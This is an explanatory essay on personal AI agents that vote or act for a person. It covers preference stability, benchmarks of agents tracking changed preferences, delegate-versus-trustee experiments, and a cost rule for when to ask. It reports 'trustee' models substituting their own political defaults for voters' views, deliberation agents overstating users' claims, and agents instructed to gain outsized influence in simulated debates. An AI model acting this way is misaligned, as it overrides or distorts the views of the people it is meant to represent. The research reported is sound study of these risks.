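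Much of the instability came from close calls. People's answers were less stable when a statistical model of their other choices rated the two patients about equally. People also took longer over their unusual answers, so carelessness probably doesn't explain them.

Boerstler and colleagues then trained a separate model on each person's answers from each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible choices, compared with 73% for models of two different people. The 80% figure understates how consistent people are. Even models trained on answers that followed one fixed rule agreed on only 89% of choices, probably because each session had just 60 questions. Small samples could therefore account for more than half of the disagreement between two models of the same person.

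If Joan attaches sample votes to her page and makes them all in one sitting, a few of the close ones will probably not be her usual answers.

### Values over years and decades

Basic values change slowly. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people aged 16 to 84 from 2008 to 2020. Participants rated the importance of values such as benevolence, security and power seven times. On average, their first ratings correlated at 0.53 with their ratings a year later and at 0.44 with their ratings 12 years later.

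Most of the first-year shortfall from a perfect correlation must be noise, because if values really changed that much in one year, the correlation after twelve years would hardly still be 0.44. Dividing 0.44 by the one-year correlation of 0.53 gives a rough estimate of 0.83 for the correlation between people's underlying values at the start and at the end. This assumes that the ratings were equally noisy each time and that values changed little in the first year.

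Leijen and colleagues also compared how each person ordered their values in 2008 and 2020. The correlation averaged 0.61 but was below 0.47 for a quarter of people. The average was lowest among Millennials, the youngest generation in the study, at 0.48, and highest among baby boomers, at 0.64.

*Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) analysed two longer German panels, lasting 18 and 26 years, and also found that values change into adulthood, with averages shifting until about age 40. As people got older, they tended to care more about others' welfare, tradition and security, and less about success and power. A 25-year-old therefore has more reason than Joan to rewrite their page every few years, although averages can hide individuals who changed in opposite directions.

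### Wishes about treatment

Treatment wishes are closer to decisions than basic values are, and they appear far more stable in some studies than in others. Van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues (*Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events*, 2018) surveyed Dutch people with advance directives every 18 months for six years, starting with 5,726 members of two associations that supply the forms. Etkind, Lovell and colleagues (*The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, 2020) questioned 82 frail older people in London up to three times in 24 weeks. Eneslätt, Helgesson and Tishelman (*Same, same, but different?*, 2021) twice asked 52 Swedish adults, most of them retired, to choose the ten statements that mattered most to them from a deck of 37 cards about the end of life.

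| Study | What people answered | Interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| van Wijmen and colleagues | Whether their wishes had changed | 18 months | 97–98% said their wishes were the same or stronger |
| Etkind and colleagues | How important each of six goals was | 24 weeks | 61–86% gave stable ratings, depending on the goal |
| Etkind and colleagues | Which goal mattered most | 24 weeks | 82% changed their answer at least once |
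| Eneslätt and colleagues | Which ten cards mattered most | 5.5–12 months | The median person chose 60% of the same cards again |

Much of the contrast comes from the questions. The Dutch participants judged for themselves whether their wishes had changed, and answered only if they had recently experienced an event such as an illness or a death in the family. They had also joined associations with firm views about how life should end. In London, most people rated five of the six goals as important, so a small shift could change which goal came first.

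People's rankings changed more easily than their ratings, which is a problem for Joan because her vote on the apartments depends on which of her concerns matters most. But when Eneslätt and colleagues examined 12 of the interviews closely, people's reasons seemed more stable than the cards they picked, so Joan could write down why buses matter to her as well as where they rank.

The studies only roughly indicate whose preferences will change. Among members of one Dutch association who had experienced a life event, between 6% and 10% changed their directive or wrote a new one in each 18-month period. Members were more likely to do so if they were in poor health, had lost someone close to them, or had a bad relationship with their children. In London, people's preferences tended to change when they learned something new about their health, while family support and a slow recovery tended to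 keep them stable. In Sweden, neither a change in health nor the time between interviews predicted how many cards a person would choose again.

### Why later reviews found more change

*Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies of 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, at least half of the patients changed their goals or wishes at least once. Earlier reviews, which relied on studies that asked patients only twice, a short time apart, had found that wishes were mostly stable. Among the 15 best studies in the new review, each additional measurement was associated with a rise of about seven percentage points in the share of patients who changed.

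Two measurements miss anyone who changes their mind and then changes it back between them. But with more measurements, people are also more likely to answer inconsistently at least once, even if their wishes stay the same. If nobody's real wishes changed and each person gave an answer that differs from their usual one to a yes-or-no question 10% of the time, two surveys would classify 18% of people as having changed, and seven would classify 52%.

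The review is therefore good evidence that a single written wish can be unreliable, but weaker evidence that wishes become less reliable over time. Neither the length of a study nor the time between its measurements had a clear effect on how many patients changed their wishes, though 15 studies are too few to rule out an effect.

Some of the changes had identifiable causes. In several studies, patients' wishes changed with their health and mood, or with how well they understood their prognosis. Murali and colleagues also describe research that measured terminally ill patients' will to live every 12 hours and found that it rose and fell with their condition. A wish that changes this quickly can return to what the patient wrote, so an outdated document may become accurate again within days.

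### Why people may not see that their page is out of date

People may expect their current preferences to last even when their situation is about to change, a mistake known as projection bias. In 2003, the economists George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin described it with a simple formula:

predicted value = (1 − α) × value in the future situation + α × value now

α runs from 0, for someone who forecasts their future feelings perfectly, to 1, for someone who assumes they will feel exactly as they do today. Suppose Joan still drives and rates frequent buses at 50 out of 100, but would rate them at 90 if she had to give up her car. With α at 0.5, she predicts she would rate them at 70. If she writes her statement of values while she still drives, it will probably understate how much she will want buses later.

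A related claim is that people think they have finished changing. In 2013, the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson reported studies of more than 19,000 people. Some people said how much their personality, values or tastes had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much theirs would change in the next ten. At every age, people reported more past change than others predicted for the future. The researchers called this the end-of-history illusion.

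The comparison sets some people's memories against other people's predictions, so if people exaggerate how much they have changed, the gap would appear even with accurate predictions. Expecting less change can also be sensible. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, adults aged 18 to 40 thought they had become more open and outgoing over the past ten years but expected no further change, which resembles how these traits develop on average. The pattern may not be universal, since *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change* reports that recalled and expected change vary between cultures.

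*Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that people misjudge change, because it compares their beliefs with data that track individuals over time. The 887 Americans surveyed thought personality changed less over a lifetime than nearly all the other characteristics they were asked about, such as health, income and self-esteem. But in eight long-running panels with 166,971 people, average personality changed about as much as those characteristics, and often more. The survey participants were judging people in general, however, and may judge themselves more accurately.

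The Dutch figure of 97% to 98% depends on people noticing their own changes, so it is too high if they overlook them. The London interviews give some evidence that they do. Some patients expected their preferences to stay the same but gave changing answers in the questionnaires, while others expected their preferences to change and they did not.

### What an outdated page costs

Suppose an agent matches 80% of Joan's yes-or-no decisions when her page is new. Later, a share c of those decisions has flipped, so that she would now vote no where she would have voted yes, or the reverse. If the agent goes on making the same predictions, it still matches 80% of the decisions that have not flipped. On those that have, its correct predictions are now wrong and its mistakes are now right, so it matches 20%:

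match rate = 0.8 × (1 − c) + 0.2 × c = 0.8 − 0.6c

If 15% of Joan's decisions have flipped, the match rate falls from 80% to 71%. The 15% is invented, because the studies of values and treatment wishes don't measure how many of a person's votes would flip. Only lasting changes count toward c, since the original 80% already includes the effect of Joan's bad mornings.

The formula also assumes that the agent was as accurate on the decisions that later flipped as on the others. This may overstate the decline, because close calls probably flip most easily and the agent was probably worse at predicting them. If it had matched only 60% of the flipped decisions before they flipped, its overall match rate would fall only to 77%. But a big event could reverse decisions that used to be easy to predict. If the agent had matched 95% of those, the overall rate would fall to 66.5%.

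Joan would have trouble noticing the change from her agent's record. Over 13 votes, a fall from 80% to 71% means about one more mistake. She would have to check more than a hundred votes to detect it reliably, so rereading her page is a much quicker test.

### Agents that miss a change

An agent won't lose Joan's page if its software sends it the page before every vote, but an agent that learns about her through conversation can lose track of what she said. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a benchmark called PrefEval. A user might mention that they dislike jazz, talk about other things, and then ask what to do in New Orleans. After ten turns of unrelated conversation, most models' answers followed the stated preference less than 10% of the time.

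Reminding the model to consider the user's preferences helped a lot. On restaurant questions, the reminder raised OpenAI's o1-preview from 50% to 98% after ten turns, and the model still scored 98% after 300. With the reminder, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 7% to 91% after ten turns but scored only 5% after 300. All of these models are now old, but in 2026 *Towards Natural Personalization* still found that capable models did much worse when conversations were longer and users stated their preferences less directly.

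Remembering a preference doesn't help if the user no longer holds it. *AlpsBench* (2026), which uses real conversations between people and models, lists changing preferences among the things that models handle badly. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) studied the problem in more detail, beginning with a 13-week study of 160 people. Participants described events they had planned and rated six preferences that each event might affect, before the event and again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the events, two to five of those ratings had changed by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of them would probably have changed without the event, since moral judgments on a similar scale often crossed the midpoint within a week.

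Li and colleagues then generated six months of conversation for each of 360 simulated users. A user might mention a new job without saying that it had changed how they liked to receive advice. Models had to choose which of five replies suited the user now. Whenever a preference had changed, one of the replies suited the old preference. The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, was right 52.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

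Changes in preferences were only part of the difficulty. The researchers had selected questions that other models got wrong without the history, and accuracy was on average only 2.7 points lower on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. When models answered wrongly, they chose the outdated option 29% of the time, slightly above the 25% expected if their errors were spread evenly. But this share was 59% in a version where users expressed their preferences only indirectly.

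A smaller test of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, distinguished forgetting an event from failing to infer what it changed. Given only the relevant conversations, including the one about the event, GPT-6 Astra was right 27% of the time and Gemini 4 Argon 58%, no better than with the full six months of conversations. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their accuracy by 22 and 11 points, respectively.

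People could usually work out how a user's preference had changed. Three annotators knew the old preference and read what the user had said about an event. At least two of them picked the intended new preference on 87% of 60 questions.

Models became less accurate when search software gave them only the passages most similar to the question, because a conversation about a new job, for example, seldom mentions the preference that the job changed. An agent instructed to record changed preferences in its notes also did worse than a model that read the relevant conversations directly.

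If Joan tells her agent that her daughter has moved away, she should also say how the move changes her views. Otherwise, the agent might recall the move accurately and still vote as if nothing had happened.

### Agents that change what their principal wants

An agent's choices could also influence Joan's preferences. Some people in the resuscitation workshops changed their decisions after reading an agent's recommendation. Her agent's votes could influence Joan even without an argument if she comes to think of them as her own.

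In a 2014 experiment, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive. Sometimes the experimenters secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected and asked them to explain why they had chosen it. People who didn't notice the swap were more likely to pick that face when they later chose between the same two again. The effect on Joan's views about housing could be much smaller, because preferences about faces are easy to shift and she would know that an agent had voted for her.

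Living with the result of a decision can also change what someone wants. In the London study, patients' experiences of care, good or bad, tended to strengthen the preferences they already had. If Joan's agent helps to pass the apartment measure, her own preferences may change as she comes to like her new neighbours or finds that she misses the quiet.

The agent's predictions can also get worse if it learns from a record that includes its own votes. If it wrongly votes against a bus lane and stores that vote as Joan's choice, it will treat its own mistake as evidence about her when it predicts her next vote. The software can prevent this by labelling which votes Joan cast herself, which she checked, and which she never saw.

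### Keeping the page current

The simplest remedy is an expiry date, after which the agent stops using the page until Joan renews it. Nobody knows what the date should be. Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, found 40 studies of changing wishes, but say it is not yet clear from research how often people should review their care plans, which parts they should review, or which patients should come first. The Dutch data on basic values suggest that a page about values could last for years, at least for an older person. Sentences about the present council or the current price of a flat could need to expire much sooner. Joan may also forget to renew a page that is still accurate, and so lose her vote.

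An agent can keep Joan's statement of values up to date by asking her again at regular intervals, but it should not rewrite the statement whenever an answer changes. Suppose she gives her usual answer to a close question 86% of the time. A single answer will then be the unusual one 14% of the time. If the agent asks on three occasions and takes the majority answer, this falls to about 5%, provided that the answers are independent and her views have not changed.

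Medical researchers have tested something like periodic re-asking. Murali and colleagues found no clear evidence that care-planning conversations between measurements made patients' wishes more stable. Re-asking could still help an agent that only needs to keep up with the changes. But Murali and colleagues doubt that even repeated conversations can capture wishes that keep changing, and recommend preparing patients and families to decide when the time comes.

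The agent could instead ask when something important happens, such as a bereavement, an illness or a move. Poor health and the death of someone close made Dutch members modestly more likely to revise their directives, but most people who experienced an event revised nothing. None of these studies tested whether reminders tied to events produce more accurate documents.

Learning from corrections has the most direct support from experiments with models. The added sentence in HorizonBench was in effect a correction, and it helped both models. In PrefEval, models followed the later of a user's two conflicting preferences at least as well as they followed a single stated preference. *HyperTrace* (2026) applies this kind of test to agents that learn as they go, and scores both their predictions and their profile of the user. But the users in HorizonBench and PrefEval were artificial, and real people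 have to notice a mistake before they can correct it.

A correction also needs a reason. If Joan overrules her agent's vote on a block of flats, she may have changed her mind about young families, in which case the agent should rewrite her statement of values. But she may only have learned that the builder leaves projects half finished, and then the agent should just add that fact.

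## When should an agent vote or act for a person, and when should it ask?

Joan's agent can vote on some measures, ask her about others, and leave the rest blank. Which it should do depends mainly on how likely it is to be wrong and how much a mistake would harm her.

### Voting agents and shopping agents

In February 2026, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed that personal AI models vote on people's behalf in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). These are online groups whose members vote on how to spend shared money and change the group's rules. Turnout is often low, which leaves decisions to a few members with large holdings. According to *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*, a post by the rival project BeTrueCore, each model would learn from its user's past actions and ask the user when it was unsure.

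A member's past votes may predict their next one well, because proposals within one organisation tend to be similar. But the plan is meant to help members who rarely vote, and they have the shortest voting records. The Near Foundation, which supports another blockchain, is also developing AI delegates for DAOs.

Other agents buy things and send messages. OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, in September 2026. They run in the background and work across the apps a user connects. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that users give the agents goals and define what the agents may do on their own.

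Agents face stricter rules when they spend money. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a payment feature that requires a security check for every purchase. Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026) reports that the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card, and approves the payment with a face or fingerprint scan. OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* describes a similar approval rule for an earlier agent, which should ask before submitting an order or sending an email.

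Buterin's agents would ask when they are unsure what the person wants. With OpenAI's payment feature, the agent asks because of what it is about to do, even if it is certain that Joan wants the item and the item costs $1. A good rule needs to account for both the agent's uncertainty and the action it is about to take.

### Tests of voting agents

The political scientist Andrew Hall tested an agent on himself in *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*. With help from Claude, he wrote an account of his views on how companies should be run, including that he prefers transparency, is sceptical of concentrated power, and dislikes proposals that put ideology before evidence. He then gave the agent a proposal from Microsoft shareholders who wanted the company to report on the dangers its AI might pose to human rights. The agent recommended voting no, and Hall recognised its reasons as his own.

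Hall had picked a hard case, because the agent had to weigh his preference for transparency, which could have favoured the report, against his dislike of ideological proposals, which counted against it. Joan's agent must also weigh one part of her document against another. But a coin flip would have had a 50% chance of matching Hall's vote, and he judged the match after reading the agent's argument, which may have swayed him.

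Hall's second test was larger, but it compared the model with a company rather than a person. Big investors often follow the advice of proxy advisers, companies that recommend how to vote on shareholder proposals. Hall wrote a prompt based on the principles of one such adviser, ISS, and gave a model 35 real proposals. With the right prompt, the model agreed with ISS on more than 90% of them (at least 32).

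An adviser should be easier to predict than Joan, because it publishes its principles and tries to apply them consistently. The score may also be too high. Small changes in the prompt's wording noticeably changed the agreement rate, so a prompt that did best on these 35 proposals might do worse on the next 35. The model may have seen some of ISS's recommendations in training. Hall also gives no baseline. If ISS opposed most of the proposals, a program that always voted no would have scored well too.

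Hall also found that altering the text of a proposal could change an agent's vote. He concluded that voters should treat AI as one adviser among several, and said he would not let his own agent vote unsupervised again soon.

### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists distinguish between delegates, who vote as their voters would, and trustees, who rely on their own judgement. Joan has asked for a delegate. Edmund Burke defended the trustee's role in 1774, telling the voters of Bristol that a representative who gave up his judgement for their opinion would betray them.

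Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, gave language models both roles. They had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary American voters. As a delegate, a model read a biography and predicted how that person would vote on a policy. As a trustee, it estimated how good a yes vote and a no vote would be for the person, from 0 to 100, in each of the next six five-year periods. The researchers then combined the six scores for each option:

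value of an option = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

Here u₀ is the score for the first five years, u₁ the score for the next five, and so on. If α is 1, all six periods count equally, and if it is smaller, later periods count for less. The trustee votes for the option with the higher total. (Another version of the experiment used just one short-term and one long-term score.)

Suppose a model gives these scores to Joan's options on the apartment measure, expecting some years of building noise followed by better buses:

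| | Scores for the six periods | Total if α = 1 | Total if α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 40, 50, 60, 70, 70, 70 | 360 | 95 |
| No | 60, 60, 55, 50, 50, 50 | 325 | 115 |

The trustee votes yes if all periods count equally and no if each period counts half as much as the one before it. Joan's page doesn't include the scores or α, so someone else has to supply them.

Fulay and colleagues also asked each model for its own position on every policy, with no voter to represent. On policies that divide experts, such as immigration and the minimum wage, these default positions leaned liberal. The trustees' votes were closer to them than the delegates' votes were:

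| Model | Delegate's votes that matched the model's default | Trustee's votes that matched it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

(The trustees in the last column gave heavy weight to the long term.)

On average, delegates cast 59% of votes for more immigration and trustees cast 92%. The change was largest for voters whose views differed most from the models'. Among Republicans, the share of votes that matched the model's default rose from 19% to 62%, while among Democrats it fell from 92% to 86%. The share rose by 22 points among people earning under $50,000 and by 5 points among those earning over $100,000.

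Trustees also voted more often for policies that most experts support, with support for limits on carbon emissions rising from 75% to nearly 100%. But the models' default positions agreed with the experts on all of these policies, so we can't tell whether the trustees' votes reflected evidence about each voter's interests or just the models' defaults. The smallest model, GPT-4o mini, agreed with the experts less often as a trustee than as a delegate, mostly because its answers on some policies changed with the wording.

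None of the voters were real, so the experiment can't show whether the delegates voted accurately. Models tend to exaggerate the differences between parties, and the delegates may have voted as if Republicans were more uniformly conservative than they are. If so, the trustees seemed biased partly because they didn't follow that stereotype.

The experiment still gives Joan a good reason to keep her agent as a delegate, since a model that decides what is best for her may replace her politics with its own. If the agent predicts that she will vote for something that would harm her, it can warn her before the vote.

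### Agents that speak for people in discussions

On Habermolt, the website where agents deliberate for absent users, each agent checks the open debates on a schedule its user sets and joins only those for which it judges its notes about the user sufficient. It is also instructed to say that it has no clear position if the notes give no clear signal.

These judgements may be too generous. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within each debate were, with 1 meaning most alike. Opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users averaged 0.745, and those written after an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. This suggests that agents sometimes joined debates without knowing what was distinctive about their user's view. The comparison is rough, because only 33 opinions followed an interview and those users may already have had more varied views. Agents with longer notes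 did not write more distinctive opinions.

Users could correct their agents, but only 8 of 91 revised an opinion. The rest may have been satisfied, or may never have looked. Some corrections softened claims the agent had overstated. One changed the description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. The agents' instructions forbade hedging, which may have caused some of this exaggeration. An agent that leaves out its user's doubts will also seem too certain when it decides whether to ask.

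In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) asked 746 Americans what it was like to be represented. Each participant divided a budget among four AI safety priorities using three procedures, in random order. In one, the participant debated with four AI agents that represented imaginary people. In another, an agent interviewed the participant and then debated in their place. In the third, a single AI system interviewed the participant and wrote the budget without a debate.

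Participants rated speaking for themselves 7.6 out of 10 on average, being represented 6.9, and the single system 6.1. They rated speaking for themselves and being represented about equally fair. Anthis and colleagues report that, on a longer questionnaire, representation closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single system and speaking for oneself. On the ten-point ratings, it closed about half.

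Participants generally agreed that their agent represented their opinions accurately and didn't say anything they wouldn't have said. Some disliked how readily it compromised, and one felt "steamrolled". About 80% were moderately or extremely worried that people could manipulate such a system. They had reason to be, because in nearly 6,000 simulated debates, agents gained more influence over the final budget when instructed to write longer messages or cooperate less. Of the five models tested, Claude Opus 5 gained the most influence and Mistral Large the least.

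People's own budgets also changed by an average of 13.9 percentage points while their agents debated for them, and by 15.4 when they took part themselves. Some of this change is probably noise. But if taking part would have changed Joan's mind, an agent working from an interview held before the debate will argue for a view she would have given up.

Of these tests, only Hall's first compared an agent's decision with the principal's own, and it covered one decision by one person. His second used a company's recorded positions. Fulay and colleagues used imaginary voters, Low and colleagues measured how varied the opinions were, and Anthis and colleagues relied on participants' impressions. The trial of advance directives showed that such impressions are weak evidence that an agent represents someone accurately.

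### A rule for asking

An agent will sometimes be wrong, and asking takes up the principal's time. It should therefore act without asking only if:

chance of error × cost of error < cost of asking

Suppose Joan's agent is right 74% of the time, the match rate Claude reached in the lottery experiment when it had people's earlier choices, so it is wrong 26% of the time. Suppose also that each interruption costs Joan $2 in time and attention.

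| Cost of a mistake | Expected cost of acting | Cost of asking | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $26.00 | $2 | Ask |
| $1 | $0.26 | $2 | Act |

At this level of accuracy, the agent should ask whenever a mistake would cost more than about $7.70. It would need to be more than 98% sure before acting alone on the $100 decision.

Small mistakes add up, however. If the agent makes ten independent decisions, the chance that all ten match Joan's is 0.74 to the tenth power, or about 5%. On average, it gets 2.6 of them wrong. If the decisions are unrelated and each mistake costs $1, the average loss is $2.60, but if they are parts of one holiday booking, a single mistake could spoil the trip. To have a 90% chance of getting all ten right, the agent would need about 99% accuracy on each decision.

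(Real mistakes are rarely independent. An agent that misreads one sentence on Joan's page may get every decision that depends on it wrong, and do well on the rest.)

The agent can also ask about several decisions at once. Each $1 decision is too small to justify a $2 interruption, but ten together have an expected cost of $2.60. If Joan can check a list of ten in about the time it takes to answer one question, the agent should send her the list.

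The choice a person would most likely make is sometimes riskier than the alternative. Suppose the agent is 74% sure that Joan would buy a coat that she can't return. She loses $100 if the agent buys it and she didn't want it, and misses a $10 discount if the agent doesn't buy it and she did. Buying has an expected cost of $26 (26% of $100) and not buying has an expected cost of $7.40 (74% of $10), so an agent that can't reach her shouldn't buy the coat, even though she probably would. If the shop accepted returns, a wrong purchase might only mean a trip to the post office, and the agent should buy the coat.

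The simple rule assumes that Joan's answer will be right, but she may answer carelessly, particularly if she gets twenty questions a day, and on a close question she may not give her usual answer. If a hurried answer is wrong 14% of the time, asking about the $100 decision reduces the chance of error only from 26% to 14%. Asking is still worthwhile, because it saves $12 on average and the interruption costs $2. But if the agent were wrong only 15% of the time, asking would save just $1, so the agent should act without asking.

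By this rule, some of the checks in current products are too strict. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes an agent that notices a $300 price drop on a television the user has just bought and requests a refund once the user approves. Hardly anyone would refuse the money, and an unwanted request would do little harm. But approval has other purposes. A fingerprint scan can stop a thief from spending Joan's money no matter how well the agent predicts her tastes, and the company may want proof that she agreed to a payment.

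It is harder to judge how much a mistake matters when the agent is voting. Joan's single vote will rarely change the result, so a mistake may seem to matter very little, and under the rule no agent in town would then ever ask. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 residents favour the apartments and that each agent is right 74% of the time. If the agents' mistakes are independent, about 548 agents vote yes, and the measure almost always passes, as it should. But suppose the models share a bias against developers, so that 26% of the supporters' agents wrongly vote no and the opponents' agents make no mistakes. Then only 444 agents vote yes, and the measure fails. A town that accepts votes from agents therefore has a reason to make them ask more often than each resident would choose.

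Some people also have reasons unrelated to accuracy for wanting to be asked. In the study by Anthis and colleagues, participants' ratings of how accurately their agents represented them explained almost none of their preference for speaking for themselves. If Joan cares about casting her own vote on the apartments, her agent should count the loss of that chance as a reason not to act for her, even if it can predict her vote with certainty.

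### Does the agent know when it is likely to be wrong?

To apply the rule, the agent has to estimate its chance of error for the decision at hand. An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy. For example, it should be right about 80% of the time on decisions where it gives itself an 80% chance of being right.

The rule fails if the agent is overconfident. Suppose it is 99% confident about decisions where a mistake would cost $100. It calculates an expected cost of $1, which is less than the $2 cost of asking, so it acts. If it is actually right only 74% of the time, each of those decisions costs Joan $26 on average. An underconfident agent does less damage, but it keeps interrupting her with questions about decisions it could have predicted correctly.

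Good calibration isn't enough, because an agent that reports 74% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated if it is right 74% of the time overall. To be useful, its confidence also has to be higher on the decisions it gets right. The lottery experiment suggests one way to achieve this. When people's choices and written instructions supported the same prediction, it was right about 80% of the time, but when they conflicted, the prediction from choices was right only about 56% of the time. If a mistake costs $8 and asking costs $2, the agent can use this difference:

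| Policy | Average cost per decision |
|---|---|
| Always act | $2.08 |
| Always ask | $2.00 |
| Act when the sources agree (75% of decisions), ask when they conflict | $1.70 |

Joan's page and her petition may conflict on the apartment measure, so by this test her agent should ask.

An agent can also be calibrated for people in general but not for Joan. Suppose it is right 90% of the time for half its users, whose views are fairly typical, and 58% of the time for the other half. If it reports 74% confidence for everyone, its confidence matches its overall accuracy. But for people with unusual views, the chance of error is 42% rather than the 26% its confidence implies, so the agent will ask them too rarely. This problem could arise in practice, because digital twins are less accurate for people whose politics are far from the centre.

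The available evidence on individuals is not encouraging. The decision models tested on Lithuanian employees were poorly calibrated, and in the study of interviews about policy, longer transcripts sometimes made a model more confident in its wrong predictions. Neither study tested an agent that votes for a person using that person's own value document. Habermolt's agents judge whether they know enough about their users, but Low and colleagues did not check those judgements against the users' own decisions.

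Joan can't rely on her impression of the agent either, since people in the lottery experiment were hardly better than chance at picking which of two agents would predict them better. She would have to keep a record in which the agent writes down its prediction and confidence before each vote. Joan would vote without seeing them, and the software would compare the prediction with her vote. If predictions marked 99% were right only 74% of the time, the software could treat 99% as 74% from then on.

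Joan would need to make around 75 decisions herself to measure the agent's overall accuracy to within about ten percentage points, and many more to check its accuracy at each level of confidence. A developer could pool records from many users to get a first estimate, then adjust it as Joan's own record grew. But her record would become less reliable as her views changed.

The agent should also ask Joan about some decisions where it is confident of her answer. If it asks only when it is unsure, it can't measure how often its confident predictions are wrong. It could ask her about one in ten of its confident decisions, chosen at random, which would cost an average of 20 cents per confident decision if each interruption costs $2.

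### What would happen without the agent

Without an agent, Joan often wouldn't vote carefully on everything, so an agent that is wrong a quarter of the time should be compared with the votes she would actually cast. Hall describes California's November 2024 ballot, which had ten statewide propositions and a 128-page official guide, followed by judges, school boards and water districts. Most voters he knows research the top of the ballot, then guess or leave blanks toward the bottom.

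Suppose that Joan would leave a measure blank. An agent that is right 74% of the time adds a vote to her side with a probability of 0.74 and to the other side with a probability of 0.26, so on average her side gains 0.48 of a vote. Here is how that compares with her other options:

| What happens | Chance of a vote for the side she would favour after careful thought | Average gain for that side |
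|---|---|---|
| Joan studies the measure and votes | 100% | 1.00 |
| The agent votes | 74% | 0.48 |
| Joan skims the summary and votes | 70% (invented) | 0.40 |
| Joan guesses | 50% | 0 |
| Joan leaves it blank | | 0 |

The agent's 74% accuracy comes from choices between lotteries and could be much lower for votes on water districts. But any agent that is right more than half the time is better than a blank vote, if its mistakes are independent of other agents' mistakes. If the town's agents share a political leaning, thousands of votes that residents would never have cast could shift the result in the same direction, and blank votes would be better.

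Voters can also leave a contest blank on purpose. Joan may skip the water district race because she thinks people who know the candidates should decide it. An agent that fills in every line would override that choice, so her page should include instructions for contests she would normally skip.

Outside elections, when neither the person nor an agent makes a choice, a default often applies. For example, a buyer can lose $300 because nobody noticed a price drop on a television, and workers who never choose a retirement plan get whatever their employer has set up. An agent that proposes a change and waits for approval can improve on these defaults with little risk, because the default stays in place if the person ignores the proposal.

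BeTrueCore agrees with Buterin that low turnout and the power of large token holders are problems in DAOs, but objects to letting a machine vote. It proposes that people cast their own votes, with cryptography to keep anyone from seeing how they voted. Secrecy would help members who are afraid to vote honestly, but not those who lack the time to read the proposals.

Hall worries that people who delegate will stop thinking about politics. He and his colleagues estimate that one in five Americans already ask ChatGPT for political advice. Without a personal agent, these people may keep relying on a chatbot that has no account of their values. Joan could have her agent send her a recommendation on each measure, with the passage from her page that it relied on. The agent would vote on its own only if she hadn't replied by the deadline and had told it not to leave that measure blank.
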